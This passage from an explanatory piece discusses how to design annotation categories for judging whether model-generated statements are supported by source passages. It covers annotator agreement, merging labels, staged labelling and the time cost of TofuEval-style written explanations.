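Merging categories usually makes annotators agree more often. If A and B had a single category for added information and wrong reasoning, they would agree on 20 of the 26 sentences they both reject, up from 11, and kappa would rise from 0.22 to 0.41. Both would also put 75% of departures in the merged category and label 25% as contradictions. But the developer could no longer use the categories for their original purpose, which was to decide whether to work on the model's reasoning or on its tendency to add facts.

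Detailed labels can be merged later if agreement proves low, but only if each detailed category falls entirely within one broad category. Mis-referencing does not, because a swapped detail can contradict the passages or merely go beyond them, and the label alone doesn't show which. To record both that a detail was swapped and whether it contradicts the passages, annotators have to label the two separately.

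An operator who only wants to block unsupported answers needs just a reliable verdict. An editor needs the exact words and the kind of correction. A developer needs totals by category, which are still useful with some mistaken labels if the mistakes roughly balance out. A sensible compromise is to have annotators first decide whether the passages support, contradict or leave open each statement, and then ask what went wrong only for the statements they reject. Several people should label at least a sample of the rejected statements, so that the statements everyone accepts don't inflate the measured agreement about what went wrong.

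Written explanations like TofuEval's can partly make up for poorly chosen categories, because another team could sort the same explanations into different ones. But they take time to produce. TofuEval's annotators spent an average of 36 minutes on each set of five summaries, including the time to judge topic and relevance. That is practical for a test set of a few hundred conversations and topics, but not for checking every answer a live system produces.
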